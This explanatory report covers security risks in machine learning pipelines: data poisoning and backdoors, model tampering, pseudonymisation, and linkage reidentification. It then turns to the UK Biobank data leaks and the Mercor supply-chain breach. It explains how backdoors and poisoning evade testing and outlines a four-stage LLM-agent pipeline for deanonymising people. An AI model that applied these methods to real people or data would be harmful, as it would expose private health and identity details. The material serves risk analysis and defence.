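# Cyber risks of machine learning pipelines: compromised datasets, reidentified people and intrusions hidden by opaque models

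## What is in a machine learning pipeline, and what can go wrong with it?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. In a machine learning pipeline, people collect and join data, train a model on the data, and put the model to use. Pipelines are open to ordinary computer crime, such as the theft of a database, and to attacks that exist only because a model learns from whatever data it receives. An attacker can change how a model makes decisions without breaking into the software. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and its American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, explains that models learn their decision logic from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the logic.

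### Three hospitals and an insurer

In an invented example, three hospitals and a health insurer want one model to flag patients who may have a disease that doctors often miss, and to flag false claims, meaning bills for treatment that never took place. No partner has enough data for both jobs, because the hospitals have records of what happened on the ward and the insurer has records of what everyone charged for it.

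Each partner replaces names, addresses and patient numbers with a code. The tables will only join if each person has the same code at all four organisations, so the first hospital's data office issues the codes and keeps the key, a list of which code belongs to whom. A joining team then merges the four tables in a shared cloud account. The merged table still holds each patient's sex, birth month, postcode, admission dates, diagnoses and claims. A contractor's staff read a sample of notes and bills and label them (disease or no disease, honest or false), and an engineering team trains a deep network on the result.

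Real projects work in much the same way. *Making a Pipeline Production-Ready* (2025) describes a system for detecting respiratory insufficiency from a person's voice. Data collectors in hospitals register a unique identifier for each participant. The identifier is useful because researchers can match it to the same person's records at partner hospitals to create the training labels.

The invented partners pool their records, but they could have used federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that considers hospitals in nearly the same position, points out that federated learning does not guarantee the integrity of what each participant contributes. It also reports that organisations today tend to pool their data in clouds that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law,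 and that compliance is not the same as strong security.

Here is who can touch what.

| Stage | Who can read the data | Who can change something |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | Clinicians, claims staff, IT administrators | The same people, and anyone who submits a bill |
| Coding and export | Data engineers at each partner; the first hospital's data office, which also holds the key | The same people |
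| Joining | The joining team, cloud administrators | The same people |
| Labelling | The contractor's staff, for the sampled notes and bills | The contractor's staff, for the labels |
| Training | The engineering team, cloud administrators | The engineering team, for data, code and model; outside software suppliers, for code |
| Use | Staff who send in new records and see the scores | Anyone whose records reach the model; the engineering team, which can replace it |

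In the first row, a dishonest clinic can add to the training data without hacking anything, because its bills to the insurer become part of that data.

Most of the people in the table are insiders. *SoK*, a survey of privacy threats to language models in healthcare (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), rates insiders as the adversaries with the most operational impact during data preparation. Much of the behaviour it describes is careless. For example, a nurse exports records for a shift handover, an engineer leaves identifiers in a debugging log for convenience, or an administrator sets the wrong permissions on a shared drive. Outsiders such as ransomware gangs and state-linked groups then target the same servers and backups.

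The table also omits some copies of the data. Another survey, also shortened to *SoK* (2025), on data minimisation, notes that an adversary could intercept data between any two steps, and that the collector may keep a processed version for later models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in supply-chain guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, adds that organisations often store training data in a single location for efficient access during training. This makes the location an attractive target.

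### Reading, writing and tampering

Security specialists sort harms by the property an attacker violates, which is usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *security* defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. Hospitals depend heavily on availability. *Cyber risk and cybersecurity* (Cremer, Sheehan and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 19,000 appointments were cancelled after the WannaCry ransomware hit Britain's health service in 2017. Attacks on confidentiality and integrity are harder to detect than a system lockup, which staff notice at once.

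A breach violates confidentiality when someone reads data without permission. Cremer and colleagues define it broadly to include copying, viewing, stealing or using protected data. So a labeller who looks up a neighbour's notes out of curiosity has committed a breach, even if no file leaves the organisation. Exfiltration is narrower and means removing data from an organisation without authorisation.

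Poisoning violates integrity: someone adds or changes training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. The crooked clinic might submit many false claims that share an odd feature. If the labellers pass these claims as honest, the model may learn to treat the feature as a sign of honesty. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, pattern or topic, called the trigger.

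Tampering targets the model or the code that trains it, rather than the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, calls changes to the model "model poisoning" and lists control of the source code as a separate capability. "Tampering" is a less confusing word for both, because "poisoning" suggests corrupted training data and neither attack requires that. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, adds that a backdoor can also be hidden in the architecture, the layout of the network's calculations. It also recounts a press report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code, though little information about the case is public.

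A defence against one attack may do nothing about another. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it doesn't stop someone from submitting a false bill through the normal channel. Replacing names with codes helps after a breach, but Tahera and colleagues note that it fails against records that an attacker has manipulated beforehand.

Cryptographic hashes have a similar gap. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any later change to the file produces a different fingerprint. NSA and its partners recommend hashes for detecting unauthorised changes. Hashes do this well, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such a check only compares the data with their source. If the clinic's false claims were already in the table when the joining team computed the hash, they will pass every later hash check.

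Official accounts differ on how often these attacks happen outside a laboratory. The Australian agency states that adversaries are already poisoning training data. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that most public cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. These accounts can both be true because much poisoning involves no trigger. For example, Reese and colleagues describe attackers who gradually shifted what Gmail's spam filter treated as spam.

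### Codes in place of names

The merged table is pseudonymised, which means that codes replace the direct identifiers but additional information can link the records back to people. *Pseudonymisation*, by the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a process that turns the original records into a coded dataset and the additional information, which the organisation must hold separately and keep secure. Combining the two restores the original records, so in the example, a thief who takes both the merged table and the first hospital's key can easily recover everyone's name.

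Anonymised data are records that nobody can reasonably link to a person any more. *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, a summary of the regulator's position by the law firm RPC, gives the test as whether the business or a third party has any means reasonably likely to identify an individual. A business can anonymise data by making them coarser, so that each entry fits several people, or by adding randomness, so that no one can be certain whom a record describes. RPC also stresses that identifiability depends on context and lies on a spectrum. A coded file can be pseudonymised for the hospital that has the key, but the ICO accepts that the same file may be anonymous for a recipient without the key.

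Reidentification means working out which person a nameless record describes. Whether it is possible depends on what else is in the file. Birth month, postcode and sex are quasi-identifiers, meaning that each fits many people but the combination may fit only one. Tahera and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to attempt reidentification using other datasets, including insurance claims, leaked registries and data stolen in earlier hospital breaches. Joining data makes this easier because every partner adds columns to match on, though those columns are also the reason for building the table.

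### What training leaves behind

A deep network is a long calculation arranged in layers. A record goes in as a row of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, combines the results and passes them on, until the last layer produces a score. The weights start out more or less random, so the first scores are useless.

Training improves them by repetition. The training program runs some labelled records through the network and computes the loss $L$, a measure of how far the scores fall from the labels. It then moves each weight $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

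$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The fraction is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The engineers stop after many of these steps, and the final weights and the architecture together make up the model. A poisoned record changes the weights in the same way as a clean one, and the final weights don't show which record caused which change.

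This is why models are opaque, meaning that it is difficult to tell from a model's weights why it gives an output, or what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Engineers can print every weight, but they can't read the weights as they could read a rule such as "flag any claim dated after the patient's death". *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* notes that when models are trained on health and business records, the result "may not be understandable even to the model designer".

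Testing a model is the obvious substitute for reading it, but tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and Reese and colleagues report that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing. Most defences are in use because they seem to work, without proof that they do. Vassilev and colleagues note that parts of modern cryptography have proofs of security under stated conditions, while the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs.

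The finished model can also leak data. A model may memorise its training data, meaning that it retains details of single records beyond the general patterns. If it does, someone who can only send queries and see the scores may still learn about the patients. In membership inference, for instance, an attacker uses the model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training set. Vassilev and colleagues caution that such attacks may succeed even if the data stayed confidential throughout training. They also list backdoors among the routes to privacy loss in generative models, so an attack on integrity can lead to a loss of confidentiality.

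### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Detecting false claims, poisoned records, network intruders or backdoored models means finding a few real cases among many non-cases. Three numbers describe how well a detector does this. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases it finds. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, which is what matters to an investigator with many alerts to check.

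Precision depends on the other two rates and also on how common the real cases are. If $p$ is the share of all cases that are real, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times p}{\text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)}$$

Suppose the insurer handles a million claims a year and one in a thousand is false. The model has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 950 of the 1,000 false claims and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. The investigators receive 10,940 alerts, and precision is 950 / 10,940, or about 8.7%, which means that more than nine in ten alerts are for honest claims.

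If one claim in ten were false, the same model would have a precision of about 91%.

Raising the true-positive rate to 100% would increase precision only to about 9.1%. To make half the alerts correct, the insurer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to just under 0.1%. Vassilev and colleagues identify this need for very low false-positive and false-negative rates as a particular difficulty of using machine learning to detect anomalies in security data. Overall accuracy hides the problem because the model classifies about 99.0% of claims correctly, and a model that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

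False alarms are a problem for attackers too. Someone who uses membership inference to find the few patients in a large town whose records trained the model will also wrongly flag other people, so a high true-positive rate alone does not show that the attack exposes anybody.

### Two claims to test

Two claims about pipelines like this one need testing, and they are easy to accept too quickly.

Whether a compromised dataset leads to reidentification depends on the attack. A thief who also has the key linking records to names can identify people directly. Without the key, reidentification depends on how distinctive the remaining columns are, what other data the thief can match them against, and whether anyone tries. The link is even less clear for poisoning, where the attacker writes to the dataset and may never read it.

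The other is that opacity hides attacks. An attack that goes unnoticed in an opaque model is weak evidence for this, because it might have gone unnoticed in a readable one too. A better test is whether people would catch the same fraud, altered record or theft more often if they could read the model. Sometimes they plainly would not. With the error rates above, the insurer's detector flags 9,990 honest claims along with 950 fraudulent ones, whether it is a deep network or a one-page checklist.

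## How can records without names be traced back to people?

A thief who copies the merged table of hospital and insurance records, but not the key, has rows of codes, dates and diagnoses. To identify the person in a row, the thief needs a second source that lists names alongside some of the same facts. Matching the two sources is called a linkage attack. It works just as well when the codes are perfectly random, because it doesn't involve cracking them.

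Suppose a local newspaper reports on a woman's recovery from a rare operation, and a friend congratulates her on her fortieth birthday on a public page. The attacker looks for the table columns that record the same facts, which here are sex, birth month and operation. The attacker then puts the public facts and the table into the same format, since the newspaper writes "last spring" where the table has a date, and discards every row that doesn't match. If only one row is left, and the attacker knows that the woman was a patient at one of the three hospitals, the row is very probably hers. The newspaper had already revealed the operation, but the attacker now learns the rest of the row, which may include a psychiatric diagnosis or a claim for fertility treatment.

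The same attack can run backwards, from an unusual row to a search for somebody who fits it.

### Counting the people who fit

Suppose a table without names covers 500,000 people born over a span of 30 years. There are 720 combinations of birth month and sex, so about 694 people share each one. An attacker who knows only a woman's sex and birth month can't tell which of those 694 rows is hers. If the attacker also knows she had an operation that only 1 person in 2,000 has had, they should expect about 0.35 other people to match on all three facts.

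To get the chance that nobody else matches, let $p$ be the probability that a random person fits the description and $n$ the number of people in the table:

$$P(\text{unique}) = (1-p)^{\,n-1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{720 \times 2{,}000}\right)^{499{,}999} \approx e^{-0.35} \approx 0.70$$

So there is about a 70% chance that the only row that matches is the woman's. A tie would protect her only partly, because an attacker who picks at random between two matching rows is still right half the time. Including these lucky guesses, the attacker would choose the right row about 84% of the time. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) call the chance of choosing the right row "correctness", and call a group of records that look the same to the attacker an "anonymity set".

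| What the attacker can match on | Other people expected to match | Chance that the target is unique |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and birth month | 694 | Practically none |
| Sex, birth month and operation | 0.35 | About 70% |
| Sex, birth month, operation and month of admission (60 possible months) | 0.006 | Over 99% |

Joining the sources makes the woman identifiable. Her birth month might come from a hospital and her operation from the insurer, and neither table alone would single her out.

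The calculation assumes that the three facts are independent, with births spread evenly over the months and the operation equally common among men and women of every age, but real operations don't fit these assumptions. At a rate of one in 2,000, the table contains 250 patients who had the operation. If all of them are women born within the same ten years, there are about two for each of the 120 birth months, and the target's chance of being the only match falls from 70% to about 12%. But a woman well outside that age range who had the same operation would almost certainly stand out. The average can therefore be too high or too low, and it is most misleading for unusual patients. Rocher and colleagues tested a popular rule of thumb that treats data as evenly spread. Across 400 datasets, its error was on average 10.8 times that of their own model, which allows for some combinations being common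 and others very rare.

The attacker may also not know whether the target is in the table. If the 500,000 people are a random tenth of a country of five million, three or four other people in the country probably fit the description, and any of them could be the one in the table. An attacker who finds exactly one matching row would then be right only about 24% of the time. An incomplete dataset therefore gives some protection, but it shrinks quickly as the attacker learns more. With the month of admission as a fourth fact, the same attacker would be right about 95% of the time.

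In 2019, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye built a statistical model that learns from a sample how the columns vary together, then estimates how likely it is that a match in the sample is unique in the whole population. An attacker, or a data office concerned about reidentification, can therefore judge how likely a match is to be correct without having everyone's records.

### From a governor's records to phone locations

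In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical data of the Governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names by linking it to his ZIP code, gender and date of birth. She later estimated that those three facts were enough to single out 87% of the US population, according to Lermen, Swanson and colleagues in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

Exact matching like Sweeney's fails if a single fact is slightly off. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov avoided this problem in their attack on the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings with dates and anonymous user numbers. They compared it with public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method scored each candidate record by similarity, giving more weight to agreement on obscure films and tolerating small differences in stars and dates. It accepted the best match only if its score was well above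 the second best. A handful of films was enough to link some people. Deleting names and birth dates therefore doesn't guarantee anonymity, because details that nobody would have listed as identifiers, such as when someone rated a film, can also identify them.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found something similar in mobile phone records in 2013, where four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people. Critics replied that this might hold only for small datasets. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) used three months of location data and a simple model to estimate that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The lower bound they could prove was 22% with four points and 87% with five.

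Sweeney's 87% and the two location figures measure how many people have a unique combination of facts. To identify one of them, an attacker still has to find a named source with the same facts. Such sources are easy to imagine for birth dates and postcodes. To get four exact places and times, the attacker has to follow the person or find where the person posted them. Hospital data probably fall somewhere in between.

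### What happens as the population grows

Researchers usually test identification methods on a few hundred or a few thousand people, and it is much easier to find someone among 1,000 candidates than among 60 million. Rocher and colleagues (2025) predict how fast the success rate falls as the population grows, using a formula with two parameters. One is the average amount of information in what the attacker knows, and the other describes how much of the population falls into rare combinations. They fit both parameters to test results from a few small groups, then use the formula to predict the success rate in a larger population. For instance, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 should identify about 21% in a group of 10,000.

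As the number of candidates grows, some identification methods lose accuracy much faster than others. Recognising an author by writing style works well in a small group, but accuracy drops quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. Face recognition loses little accuracy. Rocher and colleagues forecast that one widely studied system would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph, with all 7.53 billion humans as candidates.

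That forecast needs a large margin of error. When the researchers predicted results for populations ten times the size of the test, their typical error was about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the kind of matching. At a thousand times the size, it was at least 23 points, and the face forecast extrapolates more than seven thousandfold from a test on a million faces. A low average also does not mean everyone is safe. As Rocher and colleagues point out, a method that identifies only 5% of people still identifies some, and an attacker can look for the records that stand out.

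Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, found the same limit with writing style. They asked an AI system to name the author of a news article. The system first listed 20 candidates using web search and its own knowledge, and the true author was among them in 1.2% of cases. The share rose to 78.1% when they gave the system a prepared database of authors and sample articles, so much of the difficulty lay in getting the true author onto the list.

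### Reidentification by language models

Classic reidentification attacks needed either data in tidy columns or a skilled investigator with a lot of time, so most people were not worth the effort. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can read free text and search the web, which reduces the effort needed more than it expands what is possible. Lermen and colleagues, a group mostly at ETH Zurich, stress that their models use the same clues that a competent human investigator would notice.

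Their first experiment used an agent, meaning a language model that can take actions such as running web searches. It covered 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the right answers were known. A language model removed names, links and account handles but left details such as employers and interests. The agent then received a summary of each user's posts and tried to identify the user. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and declined to answer for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

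A web agent is hard to study because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. The group therefore built a four-stage pipeline for larger tests that follows the steps of the Netflix attack.

1. *Extract.* An LLM reads everything an account has posted and writes a short profile of the person, with jobs, places, interests and details let slip in passing.
2. *Search.* Another model turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. The program retrieves the 100 candidates whose numbers are closest.
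3. *Reason.* A cheap LLM picks the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all. A stronger LLM then compares the chosen pair in detail.
4. *Calibrate.* The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker ignores every match below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer matches, with fewer mistakes among them.

Researchers tested the pipeline on 987 LinkedIn profiles, searching for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A stalker trying to find a known person's pseudonym would face the same task. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the pipeline found 45.1% of the accounts, or about 445 correct matches, and made four or five errors. An adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%.

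The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% slightly overstates the improvement, because the older method was designed for film ratings and here could use only a list of 332 attributes, such as cities and programming languages. I think the more informative comparison is with the search stage alone, which reached 4.4%. Adding the reasoning stage improved that roughly tenfold.

People are also easier to trace when they have written more. When the group tried to match Reddit users across film forums, it correctly matched, at 90% precision, 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

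The third test used real people who had been promised some privacy. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews with the 33 who talked about their past research, and judged that it named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. These interviews have no answer key, so a person had to check each match by hand, and the researchers say the exact accuracy cannot be fully verified.

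### How far these results carry over

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that profiles whose owners are known are likely to be easier to identify than average, and that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that precision should be less affected, since a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about a harder target. This is plausible, but most of their tests guaranteed that the right person was among the candidates, and a real attacker often has no such guarantee.

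They examined that problem using Reddit accounts whose history they had split into an earlier and a later half. They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This estimate is less reliable than the others. Precision that high would allow roughly one false match per million accounts that have no counterpart, but the test contained only 5,000 such accounts. If the true rate were one false match in 10,000, a test of that size could easily produce no errors, yet precision would be about 8%.

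Forecasts for larger populations are similarly uncertain. Lermen and colleagues extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale to predict 45% recall at 90% precision among a million Hacker News candidates. Rocher and colleagues found that fits of this type can give predictions that are much too high or much too low.

Language models add less when the data are already in columns. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 users, giving the attacker a few ratings with deliberate errors in the stars and dates. With eight ratings, the old method and the new models all identified at least 97% of people. With two, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 79.2%, while the old method identified 56.0%, or 60.2% when it tolerated date errors as large as those the researchers had introduced. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 identified 53.3%, though its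 results varied widely between runs. The models mainly saved labour, since they worked from plain instructions and nobody had to design the matching rule. A thief with the hospital table would not need a language model for the coded columns, but it would help with the doctors' notes.

The same group also tested search histories that AOL released in 2006. They chose 40 histories with many local and professional details. For 10 of them, a web agent found a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose histories that looked promising, this one-in-four rate can't be used as an estimate for search histories in general.

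Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, provide the best evidence so far of how much reidentification rates depend on which people are chosen. They had an LLM write fictional interviews with 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, using facts from each person's web pages. The five best of 15 model set-ups named 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's safeguards. Without web search, three models still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had retained in training.

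The match rate was far lower on real interviews. Wen and Li tested all 1,250 interviews with scientists, creative workers and other professionals that Anthropic had released, and kept a match only if repeated runs agreed on the same person. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the real test used a smaller model and a strict filter, and there is again no answer key. But the gap is consistent with the benchmark's sample of people with public web pages, and Wen and Li warn against treating the benchmark result as the risk for the general population.

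Identification rates in the benchmark varied widely by occupation. When only confident answers are counted, the models on average identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are all indexed online and together identify one person, while dozens of actors share the credits of the same film. Removing names does little to prevent identification. A standard tool masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts that at least one model had already identified, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of them.

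### Redacted court rulings

One well-known study, however, concluded that the risk was limited for the time being. In *Anonymity at Risk*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court to test whether language models could name the people in its redacted rulings. The models identified one party in 7,673 rulings. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited this finding as a sign of low current risk.

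The set-up explains much of that result. The models had to produce the name from memory, without web search. The two that identified the one party were small, with 561 million parameters each. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, was tested on only 50 of the rulings and repeatedly answered that the person was not in the text, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to avoid naming people.

A second, much smaller test came closer to a real attack. The researchers picked seven cases that newspapers had covered and mixed about 700 relevant articles with 1,000 random ones in a searchable collection. GPT-4 received the articles that best matched each ruling, and it named five of the seven parties. People did the difficult work of choosing cases with press coverage and gathering the articles, but today's web agents can do much of the gathering.

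Nobody appears to have repeated the Swiss test with such an agent. The nearest evidence is in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), which tested a small reasoning model on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to fill in masked details using a library of background texts. With case summaries, legal reports and similar material in the library, the model recovered 15.3% of all details, but only 6.6% of direct identifiers such as names. With the original judgments in the library, it recovered 57.2% of all details and 81.5% of direct identifiers.

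These figures count recovered details, and a recovered date or town does not necessarily identify anyone. They may also be too high, because the unredacted judgments are online and the model could have seen them in training. Charpentier and Lison raise this problem in an earlier paper, *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025). Still, the large difference between the two libraries suggests that the attacker's other sources matter at least as much as the redaction.

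In an older study, researchers at the University of Zurich linked court rulings with other public records and uncovered hidden identities in 84% of the judgments in under an hour, according to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*. These were the identities of drug companies and their medicines, which appear in official registers. A private defendant whom no newspaper has named would be much harder to identify.

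The 2023 result is therefore poor evidence that redacted rulings are safe from a current agent with web access, though this doesn't mean that the people in most of them are easy to identify.

Some evidence on medical notes is more encouraging. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, describes tests of 15 programs that detect identifying passages in clinical text, and reports that replacing those passages has become "very safe" when enough of the programs are combined. Most patients also leave fewer public traces of a hospital stay than professors leave of their research. The woman in the newspaper story is an exception, and her row would be at risk even if every note in the table were blank.

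## What happened when large research and training datasets leaked?

UK Biobank is a research charity with health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010, aged 40 to 69. Its collection closely resembles the half-million-person table in the example of the woman and her operation. In 2026, journalists and an anonymous informant showed that copies of the data had spread well beyond the researchers the charity had approved. That spring, hackers also breached Mercor, a company that produces training data for AI developers.

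### Records published along with code

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download pseudonymised records to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract that banned them from sharing the data and required them to delete it when the project ended. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded copies, according to the Oversight Committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026).

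Many of the leaks were accidents. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with their code to GitHub, a code-sharing site. UK Biobank first noticed this in 2022. Between July and December 2025 it sent GitHub 80 legal notices asking it to remove data, according to The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*. A notice can get a file taken down, but the committee accepts that other people may already have copied it.

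In March 2026 the Guardian reported that one of the exposed files contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. The newspaper also tested whether the records could be traced to individuals. A volunteer told a reporter their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, and the reporter used these facts to find the volunteer's hospital diagnoses (Digital Health, *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, 2026).

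This roughly matches the calculation for birth month and a rare operation. Unlike a stranger, though, the reporter had the volunteer's cooperation and knew that this person was in the study. Without that knowledge, a single matching row could easily belong to someone else. A former partner or colleague, however, might know everything the reporter knew. The one reported test succeeded, but a single test isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

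### What UK Biobank and its critics disagree about

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that the files contained no names, addresses, dates of birth or health service numbers. He added that after 14 years "we have no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified", as Digital Health reported.

In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley accuse the charity of downplaying the exposure. They cite research showing that such records are often unique, and argue that this is why UK law doesn't let the removal of identifiers alone determine how much protection data need. Luc Rocher is not a neutral observer, having co-written much of that research and commented on the Guardian's test for the newspaper, but the test supports the argument.

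Collins and the pair of Rocher and Morley can both be right, because Collins was describing what the charity knows to have happened, while Rocher and Morley were describing what someone could do with the files. A June statement by the chair of UK Biobank's committee is harder to defend. The chair wrote that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information" and gave rare occupations and free text as examples. The charity does withhold those, along with the name of the hospital that admitted a patient. But it supplies month and year of birth, which is a standard quasi-identifier and one of the two facts the reporter used.

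Rocher and Morley worry more that people will stop sharing data. Care.data, a planned database of family doctors' records in England, collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out. The reaction at UK Biobank has been much smaller so far. The charity had begun writing to about 425,000 participants about the sale listings, and by 22 May 2026, 158 had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw.

### The listings on Xianyu

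On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

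UK Biobank's analysts traced the leaked data by matching the codes in a seller's screenshot or sample to the project that had received them. The explanations of how the data got out came mostly from the hospitals, and the charity's committee says it could do little to verify them independently.

| Listing | What the analysts established | What the hospitals said, or what remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
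| First | The seller's screenshots matched data from a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's login, exported the data and advertised them |
| Second | Codes in a screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset on offer matched a different project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Nobody has explained how codes from the Beijing project ended up in the advertisement |
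| Third | An extract matched a project at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account, exported the data and advertised them |

It is not certain how much data the sellers had. According to the German broadcaster DW, government minister Ian Murray told Parliament that at least one dataset "appeared to contain data from all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers". In the first listing, the seller offered data from all 500,000, but the screenshots the seller sent to UK Biobank showed only part of it. The data for sale probably did not include genomes, although The Next Web reported that it did. The committee describes tables of health records and says that researchers have never been able to download whole genome sequences.

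All three datasets came from the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service that most researchers have had to use since 2024. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nothing checked whether the exported files contained participants' records. The committee believes the people involved modified the data and then exported them as results.

It also believes that nobody bought anything from the three listings. Murray told Parliament that "the vendor", apparently Alibaba, did not think there had been any purchases. This is limited reassurance, because Xianyu can't deliver data. Its sellers use other channels, such as a cloud drive, and a marketplace has no obvious way to track what changes hands there. UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract of the data in the third listing. Alibaba removed the listings within days, but removing a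 listing doesn't delete the seller's copy of the data.

### How UK Biobank found out

UK Biobank was already paying a company to watch the internet and the dark web for its data. It also ran automated searches of code-sharing sites for participants' records. An independent risk expert appointed by the Oversight Committee found that none of the charity's controls had alerted it to any of the listings, and that without the email it might never have known about them.

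A second anonymous informant, also from outside the charity, wrote on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. The charity could not conclusively link the sample dataset that came with the message to any project, but it linked a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University.

The company that runs the platform reports unusual downloads only after they have happened. UK Biobank's committee says that staff are now going through activity logs dating back to mid-2024, but these may be incomplete, so some of the evidence may be lost.

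UK Biobank also can't tell from the logs what happened to older copies. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs when their contracts ended. Some probably deleted the data but never filled in the form, and UK Biobank has no quick way to tell which.

### Events since June 2026

The committee made nine recommendations, including a security team for the charity and audits of deleted data. It also wants outside research into the risk of reidentification that accounts for the newest AI models, because it found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in existing work. The committee also worries that a model trained on the records might reproduce them.

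Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening of the platform from September, at first without downloads of results, but the reopening was delayed. According to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements. In mid-November the charity was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, mentions a "staged reopening" but not whether anyone has regained access.

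In April, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, began questioning UK Biobank about the incident, and the ICO's criminal investigators began looking into whether a third party had committed an offence. Neither enquiry appears to have produced a public finding yet.

### Mercor and the LiteLLM package

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its contractors do the same kind of work as the people who labelled notes and bills for the three hospitals.

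The attackers reached it through another company's software, a free and widely used package called LiteLLM that connects applications to AI services. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP added malicious code to the package that collected passwords and access keys from the computers where it ran. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), TeamPCP had earlier compromised a security scanner called Trivy and through it obtained the login of someone who maintained LiteLLM. The malicious versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, but programmers typically download the package millions of times a day.

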